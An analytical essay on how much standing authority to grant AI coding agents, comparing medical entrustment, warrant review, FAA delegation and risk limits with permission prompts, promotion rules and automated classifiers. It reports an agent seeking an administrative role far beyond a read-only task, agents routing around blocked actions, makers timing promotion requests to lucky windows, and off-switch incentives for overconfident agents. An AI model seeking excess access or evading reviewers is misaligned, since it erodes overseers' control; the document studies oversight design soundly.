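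The scheme separates permission for a single occasion from permission for the future. A supervisor may let a trainee handle a patient tonight because the case is simple and help is close. Before letting the trainee handle all such patients, the programme is meant to collect observations from several people over time and make a formal decision, often by committee. In contrast, a coding agent's permission prompt requires no more thought for standing authority than for a one-off approval.

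Hospitals have good reason not to rely on trainees' assessments of their own competence. In 2006, David Davis and colleagues reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with outside measures. Of 20 comparisons, seven showed a positive relationship and 13 showed little, none or an inverse one. In several of the studies, the least skilled and the most confident doctors assessed themselves least accurately. The studies included qualified doctors as well as trainees, so experience doesn't seem to make self-assessment reliable.

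In a 2008 study based on observations and interviews of clinical teams, Tara Kennedy and colleagues found that when deciding how much independence to give trainees, supervisors considered whether they were conscientious, truthful and aware of their own limits, as well as their knowledge and skill. A trainee who knows when to call for help is safer to leave unsupervised than a slightly more skilful one who doesn't. But trainees worry that asking for help will make them look incompetent, so a supervisor can't assume that a trainee who hasn't asked doesn't need it.

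Supervisors tend to grade leniently, and two supervisors may grade the same trainee quite differently. Jennifer Weller and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of the question supervisors were asked. In a 2014 study of trainee anaesthetists, they asked supervisors for the usual grades and also asked how closely each trainee had needed supervision during the case. The answers about supervision were much more reliable, and they identified some trainees who were performing below expectations. Anaesthetists decide every day whether they can leave the room, so they had practice in making this judgment.

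Someone reviewing an agent's work might likewise find it easier to say how closely they would need to watch it next time than to rate it out of ten. This is a guess, because Weller's supervisors knew the work well and had watched the trainee do it, while many users of coding agents lack that knowledge and haven't watched the agent work.

A supervisor can take a case back at any time, and trainees expect this when a patient gets worse. Ten Cate and colleagues also recommend that a formal entrustment expire if the trainee doesn't practise the task for a set period.

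### What separated success from failure

The decision-maker's independence doesn't explain the results. Utah's judges are probably the most independent of the four groups, since they don't work for the police or profit from a search. A hospital supervisor, in contrast, works alongside the trainee and benefits if the trainee can take over some of the work.

The source of the evidence explains more. The judges knew only what the officers had written, and JPMorgan's managers relied on a model from the office they were supposed to limit. The FAA's two delegations offer the clearest comparison because the company and the regulator were the same in both. In one, the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS and missed the danger. In the other, it compared Boeing's certificates with its own, which gave it evidence that Boeing could not have produced alone.

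At JPMorgan, dozens of warnings came from measures that the new model didn't affect, but the bank had no fixed response to them, so better evidence would not have been enough. A breach in January led to a higher limit and a new model, while a breach in March led to a halt. If managers decide how to respond to a breach only after it happens, the people who crossed the limit can argue for the response that suits them, and by then they also have positions to defend.

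Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. A supervisor who lets a trainee treat a patient alone will usually know by the next morning how it went. Judges in Utah do not routinely learn when a search they approved found nothing, so a judge could make the same mistake for years. A user who approves an overly broad rule for a coding agent is in much the same position.

Refusal was also easier in some cases than in others. A judge who denies a warrant has to explain why and may see the application again within the hour. One officer submitted the same application seventeen times. The FAA could refuse Boeing by doing nothing, because its inspectors were already issuing every certificate when it considered letting Boeing issue them again. Boeing therefore had to show that a change was justified.

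These four cases come from very different fields, and people remember the Boeing and JPMorgan failures because they were so large. Many similar grants of authority have presumably gone well without anyone studying them. The differences above are plausible explanations, but testing them would require many more cases.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A police officer who lies in an application risks prosecution, and a trainee who hides a mistake may never qualify. These threats don't always work, as the Taylor case shows, but they give a reviewer some reason to believe what an applicant says. A coding agent has no career to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but retraining changes a later version of the model and probably doesn't deter the current one. But an agent need not share a trainee's fear of looking foolish, so it may be easier to build one that readily admits it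 needs help.

The maker of a coding agent has less reason to be careful than JPMorgan or Boeing had, because much of the harm from the agent's mistakes falls on users. JPMorgan lost its own money, and the MAX crashes cost Boeing heavily in compensation and lost sales, yet the prospect of such losses didn't make either company careful enough.

The number of requests also differs. Utah's judges reviewed an average of about 280 applications each in nearly three years, although the busiest handled around 4,000. A developer who answers 100 permission prompts a day passes the judges' average in three days. Requests may also increase when asking becomes easier. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in early 2020, and de Figueiredo and colleagues think this was partly because electronic filing had made them easier to submit. An agent can write a request in a second with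 almost no effort, but its user has no more time to review requests than before.

An agent may also act on an approval within moments. The FAA had months to compare results before it gave Boeing more authority, and JPMorgan's positions took weeks to build. But a coding agent with a bad rule could do damage before the user finishes reading the next message.

A trainee is still the same person a week after a committee's decision, whereas a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight and leave all the agent's permissions in place. Many copies of one model also work at the same time. Evidence about one copy is evidence about the others, so a record builds up much faster than it does for trainees. But a flaw in the model is also present in every copy, so thousands of users may grant the same unsound request on the same day.

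Software makes fair comparisons easier. The FAA couldn't inspect the same aircraft twice without the first inspection affecting the second, and everyone at the factory knew the inspection schedule. A developer can give an agent the same task many times from an identical starting point, randomly choose which runs a person reviews, and hide that choice from the agent.

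## Rules for raising and lowering a system's authority

JPMorgan's managers decided how to respond to each breach of a risk limit only after it happened. An organisation can instead write down in advance what evidence will raise a system's authority, who has to agree, and what will lower it. Such rules now exist for AI agents, though many depend on how often people correct an agent's work, and therefore on how well those people check it.

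### A level for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) sets out an unusually explicit promotion rule. Its agent learns how one professional works and has a separate level of authority for each skill. It starts by only observing. After a set number of sessions, a human may let it write drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews each one. At the next level it produces work for real use, but a person still approves each piece before it affects anything outside. At the top level it performs the skill independently under continuous monitoring, and the human steps in only for exceptions.

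The first move, from observing to drafting, needs only a human's authorisation. Each later promotion has four conditions:

1. The agent needs fewer corrections than before. The system groups the agent's outputs for that skill into windows of equal size and works out what share a human had to correct. The share in the latest window must be lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The agent needs few corrections. The share in the latest window must be no higher than a fixed threshold.
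3. The work scores well. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, a set proportion of the outputs must reach an acceptable score.
4. A human authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system automatically lowers the agent's level for a skill, without human approval, if the correction rate rises above a limit or the work looks too different from what the agent has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including a new human authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a mistaken demotion usually wastes some time, while a mistaken promotion could destroy a live database.

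If an organisation applied the requirement to improve literally, it would never promote a flawless agent, because an agent that has never needed a correction can't need fewer. An agent that isn't improving can also pass by luck. If people correct 1% of its outputs throughout and each window contains 100 outputs, the latest window will have fewer corrections than the earlier one about a third of the time. If the agent fails, it can try again with the next window.

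Weber and Taneja's pilot scored the quality of a language model's answers before any human had checked them. The model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a second model scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they used approved sources and offered a clear next step. The average score was 0.717 out of 1 when the model could only look up the source material. It rose to 0.957 after a structured onboarding process had turned that material into guidance on the professional's method and style. A change of topic lowered the score to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Nobody promoted or demoted an agent, so the pilot gives no evidence on whether the promotion rule promotes the right ones.

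### When fewer corrections mean less checking

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The reason is simple arithmetic. A reviewer corrects an error only if the agent makes one and the reviewer notices it, so:

correction rate = error rate × catch rate

Across a company, a rule that promotes agents for needing few corrections would tend to promote those whose reviewers check least. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 10% and its reviewer's attention declines in the same way. The reviewer would correct 1.7% of the agent's outputs at first and 0.5% later. If the threshold for promotion were a correction rate below 2%, the agent would qualify from the start, and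 the fall in corrections would count as improvement. A careful reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would correct 9% of the outputs, and the same agent would not be promoted.

Requiring a human to authorise the promotion may not help. That person could well be the professional who reviewed the system's work, and who will see a record of few corrections and remember few problems.

A quality score is a better safeguard if it doesn't depend on the same reviewer. But one of the scoring methods that Weber and Taneja allow compares new outputs with ones the professional has approved, so errors the professional missed would count as examples of good work. Their system also stores each human acceptance or correction at full weight to guide later outputs. If the professional approves a faulty output without reading it, the approval lets the error through and steers the agent towards repeating it.

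Automatic demotion also relies partly on the correction rate, which is less informative once the agent is at the top level, where people no longer look at most outputs. If a user reads one output in twenty and catches 17% of the errors in those, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time will have a correction rate of less than 0.1%, so the limit on that rate would almost never trigger a demotion. The other trigger, unfamiliar work, doesn't need an attentive reviewer, but it wouldn't demote an agent that keeps getting familiar work wrong.

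Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which somebody places known-bad items among the real ones. Their promotion formula does not include the result, but an organisation could add it by dividing the correction rate by the measured catch rate. In the example, this gives 10% both at first (1.7% ÷ 17%) and later (0.5% ÷ 5%), so the apparent improvement disappears.

This estimate can be useful even if it is rough. If a reviewer catches 5 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11%, which puts the agent's error rate at about 4% to 30%. Even 4% is twice the 2% threshold, so the agent shouldn't be promoted.

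The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the reviewer catches half of the planted errors because they are crude, but still catches only 5% of the agent's own errors, the calculation gives an error rate of 1% and the agent passes.

Reviewers also change some outputs that were sound. If they change a share *f* of all sound outputs, the error rate is (correction rate − *f*) ÷ (catch rate − *f*). If a reviewer corrects outputs at random, the catch rate equals *f*, so the denominator is zero and the formula can't give an error rate, however many corrections there are.

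### How many clean results are enough

Even with a perfect reviewer, a promotion needs more evidence than people might expect. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, which is about 3/*n* for large *n* (the "rule of three"). A run of 300 clean outputs therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. An agent that fails once in 200 attempts would still produce such a run 22% of the time.

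If the reviewer misses errors, "clean" only means that nobody corrected anything, and the same record supports a much weaker conclusion:

| Outputs in a row without a correction | Highest plausible error rate if the reviewer catches every error | If the reviewer catches 17% | If the reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

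The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If an agent runs the same tests on the same project 300 times, the results are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones.

Repeated attempts at promotion also weaken the evidence. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing a window of 100 outputs without a failure, but a 76% chance of doing so at least once in ten windows. A maker who can wait for a good window before asking for more authority for the agent has much the same advantage as Kamenica and Gentzkow's system would have if it could secretly take its test twice. Fixing in advance which window will count prevents this.

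Track records are least useful for predicting rare, severe harms. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands a day and one command in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable. It has a 97% chance of completing 300 commands without incident, but would still cause a disaster about every 100 days. With 1,000 users, there would be about ten disasters a day. Ruling out a rate that high would take 30,000 commands without a disaster, or ten months of one user's work, and a reviewer who never missed anything.

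Few organisations will collect that much evidence before each promotion, and they shouldn't have to. They can exclude irreversible actions from the promotion and keep backups. They can also create the dangerous situation in a copy of the system, where they can give an agent a hundred chances in an afternoon to delete a database. Such a test gives more evidence about that danger than months of routine work, as long as the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

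Finally, a clean record reflects the conditions in which the agent earned it. A developer may replace the underlying model the day after a promotion, or a user may move the agent from a hobby project to a hospital's billing system. The 300 clean outputs are then evidence about the previous model or the previous job.

### Authority that depends on current conditions

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. A person or organisation first sets a ceiling on that authority. Below the ceiling, the agent has only as much authority as the current evidence supports under the organisation's policy.

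Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. In Shajari's example, evaluators test a trading agent under certain assumptions about how much prices move, how easily the agent can find buyers and sellers, and how good its data is. The results support letting it trade without approval. Then a severe disruption hits the market. The agent hasn't changed and the test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to the conditions it is trading in. The system stops counting them and reduces the agent's authority, for example by limiting the size of its positions, requiring human approval or allowing it only to make recommendations.

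Some of the agent's approved orders may still be waiting when its authority changes. The system therefore gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch, and attaches that number to every approval. Suppose an order is approved under epoch 41 and queued, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the order reaches the broker. The epoch becomes 42, the program guarding the broker connection rejects the order, and the agent needs a new approval under the lower limit.

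Without a check of this kind, an approval can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Shajari cites a warning from OWASP, a software security organisation, about a purchasing agent that completes an approved purchase after the company has cut the spending limit. The quiz approval in the UT Austin lecture limits the same risk by expiring after fifteen minutes. An epoch depends on relevant changes instead of elapsed time, so it can stop an order that is a second old and leave a week-old one in force.

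Shajari also doesn't treat authority as a single scale. A change might raise an agent's spending limit while removing its permission to delegate work to other agents, and calling this either a promotion or a demotion would be arbitrary. A reviewer who sees only "level 2 to level 3" could miss what the agent is gaining.

Shajari's design differs most from *The Digital Apprentice* in how authority returns after a demotion. Weber and Taneja require a new human authorisation every time. In Shajari's design, authority can recover as soon as the evidence applies again, and a human has to confirm the recovery only if the organisation's policy requires it. People therefore mainly decide the ceiling and the policy. This spares them a stream of confirmations they might not read, but they may have to set the ceiling before they know much about the agent, and a high ceiling is itself a broad grant of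 authority.

A ceiling also limits what an agent can gain by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the earlier example based on Romer and Rosenthal, a human who wanted level 4 and was stuck at level 1 would accept an offer of level 7. With a ceiling of 5, the agent could offer at most level 5, which is only one level above what the human wants.

The scheme depends on someone listing the conditions that each piece of evidence relies on, and on the system noticing when they change. If nobody recorded that a trading agent's tests all took place during normal market hours, nothing will reduce its authority at night. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, where authority fell and recovered as intended, irrelevant changes did not affect it, and the program rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. These tests show that the software does what its design specifies,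 but not that it would prevent harmful trades.

Claude Code's auto mode has a simple ceiling and a simple form of automatic demotion. According to Anthropic, the classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

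Returning a decision to a human improves safety only if the human is the better reviewer. By Anthropic's figures, this demotion replaces a reviewer that blocked 89% of dangerous commands with people who refused 14% of them. The comparison may be too harsh, since a user who starts getting prompts after a series of blocked actions has a reason for suspicion that the testers didn't have.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

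A state government is now using staged promotion for an AI system that treats patients. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from a company called Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The ceiling is low. The software can prescribe only treatments for the skin from an approved list, and it must turn away minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and patients with severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

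| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human |

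Reaching the hundredth patient doesn't by itself move the software to the next stage. Nolla also has to show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, spend at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second, and get written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots move forward "on evidence, not on schedule". The company, not the software, requests each advance. A critical failure or a severe adverse event immediately returns the software to full human review, without anyone having to decide that the event warrants it.

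The state also controls the test, so Nolla can't choose whichever one it would find easiest to pass. Companies may propose benchmarks, but the office and the profession's regulator must approve them, with advice from outside clinicians, and the state publishes the agreement. Still, the 95% target wasn't ambitious. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's statement that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

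A 95% agreement rate is the same as a 5% correction rate, so it has the same weakness. If physicians stop reading carefully, agreement goes up. Having two physicians review each case separately should help. If each caught 17% of the errors, together they would catch 31%, provided their misses were unrelated. But both see the same proposal from the same software, so they may well miss the same errors.

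An older Utah pilot uses software from a company called Doctronic to recommend whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew over the first five months. According to a State of Utah presentation on the early data, clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If the same were true for acne, software as good as a physician could fail to reach 95% agreement, and a score above 95% might mean that the reviewers were following the software's suggestion. Physicians may instead agree more about acne creams than about renewals. The state could find out which explanation is right by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the software's choice. Like the FAA's alternating weeks at Boeing, that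 would produce a judgment that the applicant had not influenced.

The samples are also small. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the software's long-run agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. If none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That evidence would be far too weak for a drug that can kill, but it is more defensible for acne creams. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

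Utah has already tightened one of these rules. Doctronic's software could originally qualify for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of one common drug type and ten of another could have counted as enough evidence for both. The change brings Utah's approach closer to Weber and Taneja's separate levels for each skill. The drawback is that a company with ten groups of drugs now needs 2,500 prescriptions instead of 250.

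The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also lets Nolla propose changes to the plan that go beyond its three stages, but they take effect only if all the parties sign them, including the state's licensing division. Moving up a stage and raising the plan's limits are therefore separate decisions, which gives the state a chance to notice if Nolla asks for stronger drugs and not just for less supervision.

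### How broad a grant is

Users of coding agents grant standing authority on much less evidence. Someone who answers "don't ask again" at the third prompt for the same Python script has seen at most three clean runs, so a failure rate as high as 63% is still plausible. If the saved rule covers every command that starts with `python`, those runs provide almost no evidence about most of what it allows.

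Such broad rules are common, but Anthropic's figures for June 2026 don't show exactly how common. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command and 43% had one allowing an interpreter such as Python, but these could be percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule for shell commands. Nearly all the people who wrote a rule had let the agent run almost anything if the percentages are of all users, and about half had if they are only of rule writers. The 62% who had answered "don't ask again" or skipped prompts altogether include people who stopped prompts for one harmless command as well as people who stopped all of them.

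Agents can also try to use more authority than a task needs. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The auto-mode classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. The mismatch was easy to see because the task was narrow. If the user had asked Claude to "sort out our cloud account", the same role might have looked reasonable.

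The broad rules that auto mode sets aside stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to run one prohibited command may therefore also reactivate a six-month-old `python` rule without seeing a prompt about it. Shajari's design would require current evidence to justify that permission again.

### Whether expiry dates lead to review

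An expiry date is the simplest protection against forgotten grants, because authority then ends if nobody does anything. It may not make people review the grant, however, and the long record of American national emergencies offers evidence on that question.

When a US president declares a national emergency, the government gains special powers, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that emergencies declared in 1933 over bank failures and in 1950 over the Korean War were still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it.

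President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than four decades, often repeating the previous year's wording. The law also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but neither house held such a vote until 2019.

A long run of renewals, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that nobody reviewed them. The emergency over Iran supports sanctions that successive governments wanted to keep, so each president may have had good reasons to renew it. Presidents have also ended other emergencies, as Barack Obama did with the one over Myanmar in 2016. But the renewal process makes careful review unlikely. A renewal requires only a short notice, the president who signs it also uses the powers, and letting the emergency lapse would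 have immediate consequences.

A user renewing a coding agent's rule would be in a similar position. Renewal would take one keypress and mean fewer interruptions, while refusing would bring the prompts back at once. Expiry dates would also add prompts. Someone with 40 rules that each last 30 days would have to answer more than one renewal request a day on average, among the prompts that people already approve without reading.

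Utah's pilots have stricter time limits. An agreement lasts at most twelve months, and the state can extend it no more than twice. The company has to request each extension, and the state can refuse. After three years the special permission ends, however well the pilot has gone, and a permanent change has to come from the legislature or through the regulator's normal rulemaking.

A hard limit like that would be excessive for `npm test`. It would be better for ordinary rules to expire after an event that gives the user something new to consider, such as the developer replacing the underlying model or a change to the configuration file that determines what `npm test` runs. A rule could also expire after three months without use, so that users wouldn't have to answer prompts about rules they no longer needed. Ten Cate and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors who stop practising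 a task.

Renewal also gives the user more information than the original request, which offered only a description. The renewal request could use the log to list what the agent did with the permission, and the program could use the same list to suggest a narrower rule. If a `python` rule has only been used to run two scripts, the user could renew it for just those two.

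## Whether to strengthen, replace or forbid the request and its confirmation

A log of what an agent did with a permission makes it easier to judge whether to renew it, but only if somebody reads the log. There are three broad proposals for dealing with people who confirm requests without reading them. Designers can improve the conditions in which people answer. They can have a program answer instead, as Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review do. Or they can stop systems from asking for more authority, so that only people or outside bodies can start a review.

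### Strengthening the confirmation

Supporters of a stronger confirmation argue that the person who answers for the result should make the decision, since that person knows what they want and has something to lose. They add that most people who approve a bad request could have caught it. Students in Manzey's life-support study caught 95% of an automated aid's wrong diagnoses when they had training, had few proposals to check and had seen the aid fail early on. If both claims are true, designers should fix the working conditions before they take the decision away from people. It is uncertain whether they can do so without placing more of a burden on users than users will accept.

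One of those conditions is that unsound requests are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity mainly changes how readily people report a target, not how well they can tell one from its surroundings.

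Seeded checks make bad items less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in about one display in ten. The students found 68.0% of the targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always held a target and pointed it out afterwards. False alarms did not noticeably increase.

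The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. In another of the experiments, students who saw planted examples of only one letter got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not make them search more thoroughly. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted requests to delete files may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing an overly broad rule. The checks also take time. If a quarter of all prompts were planted, as a quarter of the displays were in these sessions, a user who already answers 100 a day would get about 33 more.

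Airports have used seeded checks for years. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener a message that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected images (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

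That figure may overstate the screeners' skill, because they could learn to spot the fake images instead of the weapons. When 51 of them rated 600 test images, they judged that about a third looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Somebody also has to collect the results. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, charts the share of American airports that failed to report theirs between 2009 and 2014.

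A second reviewer is the obvious alternative to seeded checks. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared the two at equal workload. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this with young adults searching for simple shapes, then tried having one person view each image and using the time saved for planted targets. People found more real targets with the planted ones but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other shapes did not clearly improve, so Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

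A few more false alarms might be acceptable for standing authority, because accepting an unsound rule could lead to the loss of a database, whereas refusing a sound one for `npm test` means the prompts continue.

Neither a second reviewer nor a forced delay has a good record of helping people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including these two, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Chen and Howe add that when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader did help, so it is still unclear whether a second reviewer helps.

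A delay may work better if it comes before people see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were right three times out of four. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing and borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

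| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Choose first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The three forcing designs did about equally well, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the meals, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a small loss on right ones. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse.

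These drawbacks matter much less for standing rules than for single commands. Thirty seconds on each of 100 daily prompts adds up to 50 minutes a day, but a user might see only one proposed rule a week. Claude Code or Codex could ask "Which commands should run without asking?" before showing a draft rule. This would also weaken the influence of a suggested answer, which Cain found a warning did not remove. But users who don't know what an asterisk allows would have trouble answering.

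Reviewers would have more time for each decision if they had fewer to make. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that always blocks some actions, always allows others and sends only the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could undo it. Reviewing whole plans would also mean fewer decisions, but a mistake in a plan can affect everything the agent does next.

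Finally, someone other than the system can gather the evidence, as FAA inspectors did at Boeing over eight months of alternating weeks. None of the experiments on permission prompts has measured what independent evidence would add, but some of it would take almost no effort to gather. For example, a program could open the project's configuration file and show the user what `npm test` currently runs.

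### What a human's decision is worth

All these remedies assume that it is worth leaving the decision with a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when that is true, using a model of a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out an action it is considering, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

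Let U be the action's value to the human, with 0 for switching off, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The gain from waiting is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average result if the human decides. The second is the best average result the robot could get alone, by acting if the action looks good on average and switching off otherwise. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. If the human's answers have nothing to do with U, waiting never helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

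The same calculation works for expansion requests. Suppose 3% are unsound and each sound one is worth 1 to the user. The table shows the average value per request if the user loses 20 or 100 from each unsound one.

| Who decides | Unsound request costs 20 | Unsound request costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all requests go through | 0.37 | −2.03 |
| Nobody: no requests go through | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer who refuses 3% at random | 0.36 | −1.97 |
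| Reviewer who catches 13.6% and refuses 3% of sound requests | 0.42 | −1.65 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% and refuses 0.3% of sound requests | 0.91 | 0.67 |

At the lower stake, a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers is slightly better than no reviewer, but the advantage would vanish if the catch rate fell to 5%, as the testers' did after 50 prompts. At the higher stake, refusing every request would be better than asking such a reviewer. A reviewer who refuses 3% of sound requests would have to catch about 69% of unsound ones to be worth asking.

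Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model an imperfect human, but a more reliable one, who is less likely to make a mistake when the resulting loss would be larger. That describes someone who has read the request and weighed it, but a person who approves without reading can't tell a high-stakes request from a low-stakes one.

The surer the robot is that an action is good or bad, the less it gains by asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less reason to accept being switched off if it is too certain what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. This is worrying because coding models regularly overestimate their chances of success. But developers can't solve this problem by making an agent doubt everything, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little confidence becomes useless.

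The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. Such a robot has a reason to leave the decision to somebody else, but an agent with other aims would need limits that it can't remove.

### Replacing the human reviewer

The main argument for automated review is that if a reviewer's value depends on judging requests well, a program that judges them better should take over. Supporters add that a program doesn't tire after 50 prompts, and that users who are interrupted too often turn their protection off altogether.

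In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which ran on another Claude model when Anthropic described it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its actions. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those blocks and lifts most of them. If a block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

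OpenAI's Auto-review handles only Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the possible damage. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it approves 99.1% of these requests. Of the 720 requests in their snapshot, it refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

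Auto-review also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings. If it did as well in real use and all seven refusals were correct, it would have let through about one unsound action among the 720. A person who caught 13.6% of such actions would have let through six or seven. However, real overreach may be harder to recognise. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real examples, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

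Figures from everyday use also seem to favour auto mode. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. A model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of sessions compared with 0.063% in manual mode. The figures are encouraging, but the controlled study with paid testers is stronger evidence that the classifier catches more than people do.

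#### Who supplies the reviewer

Critics can object that the company selling the agent also supplies its reviewer, and that it profits when the reviewer interrupts less. The first pass of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, missed 6.6% of real overreach and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second pass reduced the blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the misses to 17% of overreach. Anthropic chose this tradeoff for its users, though many of them would make the same choice.

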